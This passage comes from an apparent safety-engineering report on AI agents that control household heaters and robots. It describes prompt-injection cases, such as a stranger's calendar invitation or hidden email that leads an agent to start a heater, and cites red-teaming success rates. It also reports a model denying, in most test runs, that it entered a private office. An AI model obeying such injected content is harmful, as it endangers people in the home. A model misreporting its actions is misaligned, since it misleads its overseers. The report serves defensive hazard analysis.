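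A moderate safety impact may be fair for a boiler, which is a closed appliance that people expect to run unattended. But suppose the same invitation starts the example heater while a towel covers part of the grille and someone is asleep in the next room. This could kill someone, so the safety impact becomes critical. With the same likelihood, the risk rises from high to critical, and with the proposed defences it would be medium instead of low. The attacker and the agent act the same way in both cases, and the agent's provider would see two nearly identical tool calls.

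The operational rating has a similar problem. The team rated the boiler attack as easy to reverse because the user can switch the boiler off again. They noted that a user who is away might not notice for hours or days, but considered only how this would affect the electricity bill. If a heater has cloth on it, the same delay is dangerous because the cloth could catch fire before anyone switches the heater off.

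Rating every remote start of a heater as critical would make the ratings useless for ranking, as in the FMEA worksheet. The six likelihood factors cover how easily an attack succeeds but leave out how often a heater has cloth on it. The method therefore can't distinguish an attack that would nearly always cause a fire from one that would cause a fire in 1 of 1,000 homes.

A scoring method that leaves out the materials layer rates only the command and misses the harm it could cause. The agent's provider can estimate how easily a stranger could trigger a start command, but the heater's maker should supply the impact rating, because only the maker has tested the heater with a towel over its grille.

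### Where the attacker enters the control structure

Young and Leveson adapted STPA to security under the name STPA-Sec. According to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), the method follows steps similar to STPA's but focuses on controlling the system's vulnerabilities rather than avoiding particular threats, because one fix may address several threats. For the heater, one vulnerability is that a calendar entry alone can justify starting it. Removing that vulnerability would keep a hidden instruction to heat the study, a false appointment or the owner's own out-of-date appointment from starting the heater.

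An analyst can't find this problem using the heater's current control structure, because it only has lines for commands and feedback, and a stranger's invitation is neither. The calendar and the inbox should have their own boxes, with lines from everyone who can write to them, which for the inbox means anyone in the world.

*An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020), which deals with software updates in vehicles, separates component-based methods, which start from the parts, from system-based ones. A component-based method called FMVEA extends FMEA with vulnerabilities. It would be sensible for finding a password shared by every heater, but it would probably have trouble finding the boiler attack, for the same reason that FMEA missed the towel. The system-based methods include STPA-Sec and CHASSIS, which follows the flow of information and considers what an attacker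 might do at each point. The paper cites a comparison on autonomous vehicles in which STPA-Sec's strength was analysing the social and technical system as a whole. A team with time for both could use STPA-Sec to find the dangerous commands and CHASSIS to work out how an attacker would cause them.

Safety and security requirements can also conflict. A security engineer may want the heater to ignore anyone who hasn't logged in, while a safety engineer wants any visitor to be able to switch it off. Blocking all remote commands after a suspected attack is sensible for a heater in the study, but in a nursery it could leave an infant without heat. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a method by Pereira and colleagues, which combines STPA with a US framework for threats and vulnerabilities and checks pairs of constraints for such conflicts. It criticises the method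 for treating safety as a matter of control, not reliability, so a fault such as a worn relay would still need an FMEA.

STPA's process model is useful here because an attacker can corrupt what the agent takes to be true without giving it any instruction. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) counts content as an attack if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. An invitation to a nine o'clock call in the study would therefore be an attack if a stranger sent it to make the agent turn on the heater, even though nothing in it looks like a command.

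The team tested such attacks on five language models. A defence that detects and removes hostile content cut the success rate to 2.4 percent for attacks that planted a new goal. Attacks that falsified the agent's observations still succeeded 9.5 percent of the time, and those that falsified the task's state succeeded 12.1 percent of the time. Restricting which tools the agent could use lowered the success rate only from 17.0 to 15.4 percent, because the agent generally used the expected tools with the wrong values. For the heater, these results favour checking where the agent's information came from, as Doshi and colleagues propose, over a list of permitted tools.

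### How well agents resisted in 2026

In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, Schneier (2025) responded to the boiler demonstration by calling prompt injection a fundamental property of current language models. He argued that these models can't separate trusted commands from untrusted data, and that nobody can block the attacks as a class. Models have since become much harder to fool, but the 2026 results still support his second point.

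*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if it caused the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, left no sign of it in the agent's reply. In a home, such an attack could turn on a heater while the owner received a normal summary of the day's meetings. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scenarios with ordinary tools, which included home automation, had the highest overall rate, at 4.8 percent. The organisers call these rates an upper bound for a single exchange because contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause.

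Models released in September 2026 did better on a collection of about 1,800 attacks from such competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.1 a 0.1 percent chance of failing against one attempt and a 1.0 percent chance of failing at least once in 15. The 15-attempt figure was 9.2 percent for the best competing model tested and between 24 and 53 percent for most others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5 percent within 15 attempts on a nearly identical set, down from 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of attempts matters in a home because an attacker whose invitation fails can send another.

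A fixed collection of attacks tests resistance to attacks that people have already found. Anthropic also used an automated attacker that had trained on the same coding scenarios used in the test. It succeeded in 56.9 percent of attempts against Fable 5.1, or 12.8 percent when extra software screened the material the model read. Few real attackers have that much opportunity to practise, so these stress-test figures don't predict how often real attacks would succeed.

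In every attack that succeeded without the extra screening, a separate safety filter had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which followed the hidden instruction. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A heater maker should therefore ask the agent's provider for the results for every model that might answer, including any cheaper or older one.

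These tests cover models, but a household assistant adds its own filters, confirmations and device permissions. In *PromptShield Home*, a small pilot closer to a real home, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) acted out scenes with a television, a smart speaker and cameras, and asked whether a system should act on what it saw and heard. In 14 of the 17 scored scenes, it should have done nothing. Simple detectors, which react to a keyword or a body position, would have acted in every scene. Most of the AI configurations acted wrongly in at most one scene, but one that also received a speech transcript acted wrongly in four.

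The same systems ignored almost every genuine request, and all of them missed a real fall. A system that always refused would have scored 82 percent for accuracy. The pilot is tiny and used open models, so its percentages are weak evidence about Alexa+ or Gemini. But it shows why a test of resistance to attack also needs legitimate commands. An agent that ignores a parent's request to warm the nursery resists injection but still leads to H-2.

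### One credential, every heater

An attacker who steals the right credential doesn't need to fool a model. The heater maker's server must be able to command every heater it serves. If it accepts one staff login or software key for all of them, anyone with that credential can start them all, much as the DJI and Yarbo flaws exposed thousands of machines.

This breaks an assumption behind the failure rates in an FMEA. Suppose that each heater has a one in 1,000 chance of starting wrongly on a given night. If the heaters fail independently, the chance that three particular ones all start is

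(1/1,000)³ = one in a billion.

If three heaters share a credential, the chance that all three start on a given night is at least the chance that someone steals the credential and uses it that night. This minimum is the same for 100,000 heaters. Selling more heaters therefore raises the possible harm without making the attack harder, and the attacker can choose a winter night when people are asleep.

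The attacker may also be able to use the credential to disable safeguards. If it allows firmware updates, the attacker can remove a two-hour limit on remote heating before sending the start command. The limit and the agent's good behaviour therefore have a common cause of failure, although they would look like separate protections in the worksheet. The cut-out and the tip-over switch would still work. A maker can reduce the danger by using separate credentials for commands and updates, and by limiting how many heaters any one credential can start in an hour.

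Prompt injection can affect a fleet in a similar way. Anthropic warns that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. An average success rate hides this danger. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally fooled, the attacks worked at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models, although the average success rates against those models in the competition were low. Most hostile emails would fail in every home, but a rare one might work in half the homes that use the same model. The heater's maker therefore needs to know both the average success rate and how often the most successful known attack works when repeated.

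## Measuring how often the model does something unsafe

The rate in the FMEA worksheet, one heater start in 400 happening in an empty room, was a guess. A maker can replace it with a measurement by giving the agent several thousand simulated mornings, each with its own calendar, emails and sensor readings, and counting the wrong starts. Ten wrong starts in 4,000 would give the same rate, but the maker could also calculate that the true rate probably lies between 1 in 830 and 1 in 220. The maker could then examine the ten recorded mistakes for causes.

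Published tests of household agents and robots mostly measure one of three abilities. The first is refusing a dangerous request, such as a request to dry a towel on the heater overnight. The second is noticing a hazard that nobody has pointed out, such as when the owner asks for a warm study and mentions the towels drying on the heater. The third is carrying out a task safely and in the right order, such as getting the owner to clear the heater before the agent sends the start command. A model can be good at one and poor at another. None of these abilities would have prevented the towel fire, because the agent had no information about the towel.

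### Refusing a dangerous request

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine designs of robot agent, all running on GPT-4, on 750 tasks in simulated homes. Of these tasks, 450 were hazardous, such as putting eggs in a microwave and turning it on, and 300 were safe. The most cautious agent refused 10 percent of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions, and most of the others refused none.

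The safe tasks are there because a clumsy agent can look careful. One agent refused nothing but carried out only 16 percent of the detailed hazardous tasks, mainly because it planned badly. To separate caution from incompetence, the team modelled the chance that an agent completes a dangerous task it has not refused as

θ × (1 − α)

where θ is its success rate on safe tasks and α is the chance that it recognises the danger and fails on purpose. Suppose an agent completes 70 percent of safe tasks and 56 percent of dangerous ones. Then α is 0.2. If its planning improves until it completes 95 percent of safe tasks and its caution stays the same, it will complete 76 percent of the dangerous ones. A more capable agent can therefore be more dangerous without being any less careful.

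Refusals also depended on how specific the request was. The agent that refused detailed tasks most often refused 48 percent of requests as general as "causing harm to property", but only 19 percent when the request spelled out the steps. Requests to operate a heater are nearly always specific, and "turn on the study heater" contains no word that suggests fire.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Rumaisa Azeem, Andrew Hundt and colleagues tested how language models respond to harmful commands for a robot. Lindahl (2025), summarising the work for Carnegie Mellon University, reports that every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Several called it "acceptable" or "feasible" for a robot to brandish a kitchen knife at office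 workers, though an action can be feasible without being acceptable.

These models are now old, and the evidence on their successors is mixed. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Jailbreak tests resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Google reported 99.5 percent resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, so about one attempt in 200 works. Google released the test on 10 November 2026, the same day that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new model for controlling robots. The 99.5 percent figure is for Argon, so a robot maker should not assume it applies to the robotics model.

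Results from real robot arms were much worse. In September 2026 the group Robocurve published RoboHarm, which tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the robot-control model MolmoAct2 on five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. If each model tried each task equally often, that model refused that task every time, and the other 280 trials produced two refusals. The average refusal rate of 7 percent is far from the rate in either group. Like the clumsy agent that looked careful, an arm can also fail at a hazardous task without refusing it, so a trial without a refusal didn't necessarily end in harm.

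### Noticing a hazard nobody mentioned

Most owners will never ask for anything dangerous. They will ask for a warm study without mentioning the towel that makes heating it hazardous, or mention the towel as if it didn't matter. Tsyganskiy (2026), in *Physical-Hazard Evaluation of Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote twelve requests of this kind for a pilot study. In one, a person plans to move a tall, full freezer by tipping it onto a corner, and asks only how long to wait before switching it back on. A good answer warns that the freezer could topple onto them. Eight models from spring 2026 answered each request four times, and a panel of four models scored the answers.

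Scores for mentioning the hazard ranged from 0.41 for Grok 4.3 to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.7, where 1.00 means every judge credited every answer. Models that missed a hazard then got a neutral follow-up question about whether anything could be unsafe, after which every model scored at least 0.94. So in most of the misses, the model could identify the hazard when asked.

A heater maker could have ordinary software ask the model that question before every remote start. Yin and colleagues tried something similar with a GPT-4 filter that checked each step of a plan, but the filter also blocked many safe tasks. A maker who adds the question should therefore also count false alarms. False alarms were rare in the pilot, but only two extra items tested for them.

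Every model mentioned the hazard when the request involved firewood against a hot stove, the item closest to a towel on a heater. Tsyganskiy suggests that models may solve such items by recalling common safety advice instead of reasoning about heat. A recalled warning would still work just as well for the heater's owner. But the pilot has a single author, no expert independently checked its items, and each request stated all the relevant facts in words.

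AI models recognise hazards less reliably in video than in text. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 test, which is based partly on US hospital emergency reports. In 319 written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury from four options 92.3 percent of the time on average. On short generated videos, accuracy was 27 percent lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 percent lower for GPT-5. Models were also weaker at judging whether an action would reduce a danger, with a best score of 74 percent. An agent might know that a heater can burn a towel and still wrongly conclude that lowering the target temperature removes the danger.

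A warning also has to come at the right time. For *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 438 videos of household robots doing something dangerous, some from a physics simulator and some from a video generator. They marked when each danger first became visible and when it was too late to prevent. Claude Opus 4.1 raised an alarm in 94 percent of the videos, but in 67 percent it did so before there was any sign of danger. The alarm came early enough to help without being premature in only 15 percent. GPT-5.1 raised an alarm in 75 percent and got the timing right in 14 percent.

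Every video contains a hazard, so a monitor that sounded the alarm at the start of each one would have a perfect detection rate. The timing scores are more useful, although they matter less for a heater than for a robot. A robot can knock over a pan in under a second, but a towel on a heater's grille usually takes minutes to char, so a camera that needs several seconds to recognise the cloth would still be fast enough.

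### Doing things in a safe order

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checks safety at the relevant step of a task, because a check at the end can miss a hazard. For example, if a robot puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate, a test that checks only the plate at the end would pass the robot even though the apple is dirty. The benchmark's 161 simulated household scenarios contain 388 risks. About a quarter require a precaution before a risky step, such as moving an oil bottle off the stove before turning the stove on. The rest require action afterwards, such as turning the stove off.

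When given a general reminder to consider hazards, GPT-4o finished 81.3 percent of the tasks but only 33.8 percent safely. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of safe completion, at 42.5 percent. It handled 90.5 percent of the risks that needed action afterwards but only 30.3 percent of those that needed a precaution first. Models did badly on precautions such as clearing a towel off a heater.

The models acted more safely when the prompt was more specific. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 62.9 percent of the precautions when the prompt told it to list the hazards before planning, and all of them when the prompt named the exact safety conditions. Naming the conditions also doubled GPT-4o's rate of safe completion to 67.5 percent. The models could follow safety rules but often failed to see which rules a situation called for. A maker can therefore use the hazard analysis to write specific instructions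 for the agent. "Ask whether anything is on the heater before a remote start" should work better than "be careful", although such instructions cover only hazards that the analysts have already found.

Newer models still behave less safely when they control a robot than when they describe what they would do. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models on six everyday situations, first as written questions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models' written answers were nearly always safe, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In another situation, Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had.

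The team designed these situations to provoke failures, so the results don't estimate how often failures would happen in real homes. They do show that an agent's written answers are a poor substitute for testing its actions. For the heater, a tester should count the start commands the agent sends, regardless of what it says about heater safety in conversation.

### Mistakes with ordinary requests

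Two larger tests measure whether agents can run a smart home at all. The test by Seo and colleagues has 600 simulated episodes, with both possible and impossible requests. GPT-5.1 succeeded in 86 percent of the episodes that asked for a specific device setting, but in only 60 percent of those that asked for something to happen at a set time. Each type had only 50 episodes, so the 60 percent figure has a margin of error of about 14 points.

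Missing feedback caused part of the difficulty. The agent got an error message when a direct command failed, and it often corrected itself. But after scheduling a command, it got only a confirmation that the schedule existed, with no error if the command later failed. In a separate experiment that reported these failures immediately, GPT-4.1 recovered from between 55 and 67 percent of them. A heater that reports when a scheduled command fails could prevent some mistakes without any change to the model.

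*SMH-Bench* (2026), which comes partly from the appliance maker Midea, has 1,100 tasks in homes with up to 135 devices. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 85.2 percent of the tasks when it could query the home step by step, but only 64.0 percent of those that involved setting up an automatic routine. For tasks that change the state of the home, an agent fails if it alters any device it should have left alone, so one that warms the study correctly but also switches on the bedroom heater would fail.

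Neither result belongs in the worksheet's occurrence column, because the overall scores don't separate harmless failures, such as forgetting to dim a lamp, from dangerous ones, such as leaving a heater on. A heater maker could reuse the simulators but would have to write new pass criteria from the STPA table of unsafe control actions.

### Which results newer models have overtaken

The table gives the most capable or most recent models behind each result.

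| Test | Models | How the result stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, 750 tasks | GPT-4 | History, though refusals were still rare on real robot arms in September 2026 |
| Lu and colleagues, 161 scenarios | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Scores out of date; unsafe actions in simulation persist in newer models |
| Jindal and colleagues, text and video | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 | Text score probably overtaken; video scores are over a year old |
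| Pu and colleagues, 438 videos | GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 | Probably out of date |
| Seo and colleagues, 600 episodes | GPT-5.1 | Already well above GPT-4.1 on scheduling, but itself a year old |
| *SMH-Bench*, 1,100 tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 4 has since replaced the best model |
| Tsyganskiy, 12 hidden hazards | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Fairly recent; the best models have no room left to improve |
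| Bhamidipaty and colleagues, six situations | Claude Fable 5.1, Haiku 5.5 | Current |

Models have improved fastest on written questions, and the best now recognise nearly every hazard in them. There is little evidence of similar progress in physical tasks. An old score still shows what kind of mistake to test for, but a maker should not copy its percentage into a worksheet.

### What simulated homes leave out

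The simulator behind SafeAgentBench has no "wet" state, so a robot can pour water on the floor without making it wet, and a damp towel is identical to a dry one. Its physics is also unstable enough that objects sometimes collide when they shouldn't, which makes a sound plan fail.

Other simulators omit different things:

- **Heat.** Seo and colleagues model four conditions in each room: temperature, light, humidity and air quality. The air in the study can reach 21 °C, but the heater has no grille that could reach 300 °C.
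- **Wear.** In *SMH-Bench*, a valid command always changes the device's state, so a welded relay cannot occur.
- **People and clutter.** In IS-Bench, only the agent's own actions change the home, so no child can drape a blanket over the heater. The homes in SMH-Bench consist of rooms and devices, with no towels at all.
- **Weight.** ASIMOV-2.0 includes 164 generated images in which a robot has to obey a physical limit, such as a maximum load. Models broke the limit in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. They had to guess weights from a picture, whereas a real robot could also feel the load as it began to lift, so the test may be harder than reality in this respect.

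These omissions matter less for the heater's agent than for a robot, because the agent works only from text and a few readings, which a simulator can supply in exactly the form the real agent would get. A simulated test can therefore measure quite well how often the agent starts the heater in an empty room, provided that the simulated calendars and emails are as messy as real ones. Measuring how often starting the heater leads to a fire requires laboratory tests with towels hung on real heaters. The two results can then be combined into one risk estimate.

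### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the agent makes no dangerous mistake in n trials. The true rate of mistakes, p, may still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

In the test by Seo and colleagues, GPT-5.1 correctly handled all 50 impossible requests involving a set time. That score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 6 percent, which is the 95 percent upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, the model would handle all 50 correctly less than 5 percent of the time.

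| Rate the maker wants to show | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 400 (occurrence rating 5) | 1,200 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Below 1 in 150,000 (occurrence rating 2) | 450,000 |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a team that sees one needs around 470,000 trials to show a rate below 1 in 100,000. If the team fixes the cause of the failure, it can't count the earlier trials, because the repaired agent is a different one.

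Three hundred thousand trials is only one day's worth of commands for the 100,000 homes in the FMEA example. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, those homes would still have about three dangerous commands a day. The trials are feasible in software. GPT-5.1 took about two minutes for each of the simplest scheduling tasks, so 300,000 trials would take one copy of the model 420 days, or 100 copies about four days. With a real heater running for half an hour per trial, they would take 17 years.

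Scoring also has to be automatic, and more accurate than a language model can be. The judge model in *SMH-Bench* agreed with human experts on 98 percent of a sample, which is good for a benchmark. But across 300,000 trials, a 2 percent error rate would produce 6,000 wrong verdicts, making it hard to find the two or three failures that matter. For the heater, an ordinary program can do the scoring, because comparing each start command with the simulated state of the room requires no judgement.

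### Why the trials are worth less than their number

The 3/n bound assumes that each trial is drawn independently from real use. Testers rarely have 300,000 different situations. They are more likely to write 300 and run each one 1,000 times with small changes in wording. If the agent handles a situation correctly once, it will probably do so again, so the repeats add little evidence.

The hidden-hazard pilot shows the effect on a small scale. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned the hazard in all 48 attempts, which covered only 12 situations. If the attempts were independent, this result would put the model's miss rate below about 6 percent. If the model nearly always repeats its first answer to a situation, the effective sample size is closer to 12, and the bound is about 25 percent. Tsyganskiy sensibly calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole situations instead of single attempts, but the interval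 for this model was 1.00 to 1.00. Resampling twelve perfect scores can only produce more perfect scores, so this method can't measure the uncertainty when a model has no misses.

An approximation from survey statistics gives the number of independent trials that a repetitive test is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of repeats per situation, and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With 300 situations, 1,000 repeats of each and a ρ of only 0.1, the 300,000 trials give about as much information as 3,000 independent ones, so the bound is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. The tester can't estimate ρ from a run with no failures, because there are none to show whether failures cluster. They have to assume a value or, better, write more situations.

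Some conditions may also be missing from every trial. If all the simulated mornings are in January, the trials don't test how the agent handles an 8:30 schedule on the night the clocks change. Real homes would all face that condition at the same time.

The mix of homes can change the overall failure rate as much as the choice of model does. In *SMH-Bench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to complete 4.7 percent of tasks in simple homes and 16.2 percent in complex ones when it received a summary of the whole home at the start. The overall rate is the average of these two rates, weighted by how common each kind of home is. For the same kinds of task, it is 5.9 percent with nine simple homes for every complex one, and 15.1 percent with nine complex homes for every simple one.

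A random sample of homes doesn't fully solve this, because the homes where a mistake does most harm may be rare. If 2 percent of the heaters are in nurseries, a representative set of 300,000 trials includes only 6,000 nursery trials. If the heater does nothing unsafe in those trials, that shows only that the nursery rate is below 1 in 2,000, which is weak assurance for parents. The maker should test nurseries separately, with far more trials than their share of sales would give them, and report the nursery rate separately.

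### Why a new model version resets the count

All of these trials test one version of the model with one set of instructions and tools. When the provider replaces the model, the old trials no longer count towards the bound, because the new version may fail in situations that the old one handled. A generally better model can still be worse at a particular task. In the test by Seo and colleagues, GPT-4.1 did worse than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on requests that hinted at a need, such as a complaint that a room felt sticky. It tended to fade lights over two or three seconds when its instructions called for an immediate change.

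The heater's maker may not know that the version has changed. Tsyganskiy fixed the provider and the model name for every request, but notes that the listed release dates don't identify an exact version. A maker should ask the agent's provider to include a version identifier with every tool call and to give notice before changing the version. Without these, the maker can't tell which commands its test results cover.

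Rerunning the old situations on the new version is still worthwhile because it can show within hours that something got worse, for example if the previous version passed all 300 and the new one fails five. But passing all 300 shows only that the rate of unsafe behavior is below 1 in 100. To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000 again, the maker would have to run all 300,000 trials on the new version, and a provider that updates its model every month may replace that version soon after the test is finished.

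## Safeguards below the model and the combined risk

A maker who can't rerun 300,000 trials every month can put more of the protection into parts that behave the same way whichever model sends the commands. The cut-out in a heater, for example, doesn't change when a provider replaces the household agent's model, which can happen overnight.

### Which safeguards earn credit

Chemical engineers use a method called layer of protection analysis. The analyst starts with an event such as a stuck valve, then lowers the estimated risk for each safeguard that would still prevent the accident. Engineers call this crediting the safeguard. According to Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, the key condition is that the safeguard is independent, meaning it works whatever caused the event and even if other credited safeguards have failed.

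The amount of credit depends on the safeguard. For a first estimate, a table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives a relief valve a failure probability of 1 in 100 and a plant's ordinary control system 1 in 10. The heater's firmware is closer to the control system. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) describes plant safeguards that are "almost" independent because they have separate parts but share something like an electricity supply. Safeguards in a heater's firmware share an update channel, through which the maker's server replaces the firmware.

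A hazard analysis of a household product can credit a safeguard with reducing risk only if neither the model, the network nor the update channel can disable it.

| Safeguard | How it works | What could disable it from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal cut-out | Opens the circuit when its own position gets too hot | Nothing |
| Tip-over switch | Opens the circuit when the heater leaves the upright position | Nothing |
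| Speed and force limits | Cap how fast a robot moves and how hard it pushes | An update, if the cap is a number in the firmware |
| Wired stop button | Cuts the power to the motors | Nothing, if software cannot restore the power |
| Run-time limit | A timer in the firmware ends the heating | An update |
| List of permitted commands | The heater refuses any command that is not on the list | An update, or a stolen server credential if the list is on the server |
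| User confirmation | Software asks the owner before a risky command | Anyone who can send commands without going through that software |
| Local control | A button or phone app works without the internet | An update, unless the button itself cuts the power |

The analyst has to credit a safeguard separately for each hazard. For example, a tip-over switch passes the independence test but does not protect against a towel on an upright heater.

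### How a thermal cut-out misses a fire

Lee (2019), in *A Preliminary Analysis of Hyperthermia Deaths Associated with Electric Room/Space Heaters*, examined a small heater with a cut-out much like the one in the example. In the cut-out, a strip of two metals bends when it gets hot enough and opens the contacts.

The cut-out itself can fail. In *Final Report on Fixed-Position Electric Heaters*, Butturini (2002) describes a 1997 recall of heaters whose plastic cut-outs could crack and fail with the contacts closed. Cut-outs that reset themselves can also wear out. Butturini calculated that a heater cycling on such a cut-out would use up the cut-out's tested life of 100,000 cycles in 1.6 to 6.2 years. A cut-out can also act too late. CPSC's *Vornado Air Recalls SRTH Small Room Tower Heaters Due to Fire Hazard* (2026) covers about 255,000 heaters with a fan blade that can come off. The heater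 then overheats, and melted parts can ignite if the cut-out or fuse does not open in time.

A working cut-out can miss overheating if it is in the wrong place. When Butturini put a barrier nine inches in front of a fan heater, the cut-out stayed closed while parts of the heater's metal box passed 120 °C. Butturini (2014) later noted in *Evaluation of an Infrared Distance-Measuring Sensor* that these controls are less likely to open when the overheating is outside the heater. Most of the fires in the 2002 investigation began outside the heater, usually in towels, clothing or bedding. In three of these fires, the owner had turned the thermostat to its lowest setting and thought the heater was off. When the room got colder, the mechanical thermostat started the heater, and something nearby caught fire. The household agent in the towel fire also starts a heater beside fabric.

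The type of heater also matters. Butturini draped cotton over baseboard heaters and bypassed their cut-outs, but the cloth never came close to igniting. A radiant heater with an exposed coil quickly ignited whatever he draped over it.

One remedy is a sensor that detects fabric. The infrared sensor in the 2014 test did so from up to three feet away, whatever the fabric's colour. But its beam was no more than two inches wide at a distance of 15 inches, so a heater might need several, and shiny surfaces could cause false readings. Most heaters on sale have no such sensor, according to J.S. Held's *Common Causes of Electric Space Heater Fires* (2022). A maker who adds one should wire it to break the circuit directly. If it only sends a signal to the firmware, an update could stop the heater from responding to it.

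The cut-out deserves no credit as a safeguard against an overheated room (H-3 in the STPA analysis). In Lee's test, the heater drew in air at 43 °C for two hours and its cut-out never opened. Lee found five deaths between 2008 and 2018, four of them of young children, in rooms overheated by heaters that seemed to be working normally. According to CPSC's *UL STP 1278 working group on hyperthermia and portable heaters meeting* (2021), a task group was developing proposals in December 2020 to address such incidents in small rooms.

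### Tip-over switches, force limits and stop buttons

Lee's heater had a small tip-over switch in its base. According to J.S. Held, a portable heater must pass a test that simulates the most severe way it could fall to get a UL listing. At home, the heater might come to rest against a sofa with a book still pressing on the switch. The example heater's tip-over switch also sends no signal to the firmware, so if a child knocks the heater over and stands it up again, it resumes heating at once, perhaps now facing the curtains.

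Speed and force limits do a similar job in products that move. The energy of a moving machine is

E = ½ × m × v²

so a 100 kg mower carries 50 joules at one metre per second and 12.5 joules at half that speed. A motor too weak to push hard keeps its limit through any update, while a limit stored as a number in the firmware does not. Neither kind accounts for what the robot is holding. A slow, gentle arm can still tip boiling water onto a child.

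A stop button helps only if somebody can reach it and it cuts the power directly. If it only sends a stop command to a computer, other software may start the machine again, as Makris reported about the Yarbo mower. A two-legged robot falls when it loses power, so it may need a brake or a controlled crouch that works without the main computer.

### Timers and permitted commands

A two-hour limit in the heater's firmware would have helped the owner who left the house as the Wi-Fi dropped. It would not have prevented the towel fire, because cloth against a hot grille can char within minutes. The timer can also fail without an attacker if every new "on" command resets it, since an agent that repeats the command each hour will keep the heater on all night. The firmware should count the total heating time since a person last touched the controls. Even then, a firmware timer cannot stop the current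 if the relay has welded shut.

A list of permitted commands can exclude the dangerous command. Matter, a standard for home devices, has an optional feature called OffOnly for products that regulations forbid anyone to switch on remotely. A device with this feature accepts "off" and must not support "on", according to the documentation of matter.js, a software implementation of the standard. The matter.js definition of a cooktop uses the feature.

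An off-only heater could not be turned on remotely in an empty room, whether because of a bad calendar entry or a hostile email. But the restriction applies to Matter commands, and many products also connect to their maker's own cloud, so the heater has to enforce it on both routes. The owner would also lose the ability to warm the study before a call, which is probably why they bought a connected heater.

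### Asking the owner first

Google's *Secondary User Verification* lists the commands for which device makers must have the assistant ask for a PIN. They include unlocking a door, opening a window or garage, and switching a camera on or off. Heaters are not on the list. The only mandatory check for setting a temperature is a yes-or-no question for air conditioners in Japan. The list seems intended to prevent burglary and spying more than fire. Google's *Policy changes and certification requirement updates for Smart Home Actions* also gave developers permission to let users opt out of the check.

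People who do get such questions often approve them without much thought. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97 percent of its permission requests. Anthropic then had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

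Anthropic published these figures to justify an automatic check that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than a homeowner would. Even so, an owner who approves two heater starts a day will answer 50 requests within a month. Users looked harder at larger decisions, rejecting 39 percent of the agent's plans. Owners should therefore review requests more carefully if the heater asks only about unusual starts than if it asks every time.

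An owner who answers a confirmation request from the office still can't see the towel on the heater. A button on the heater that permits one remote start would require someone to go there and press it. An owner who does this at bedtime will notice a towel already hanging over the grille, but won't see a blanket that a child adds at seven the next morning.

### Control without the cloud

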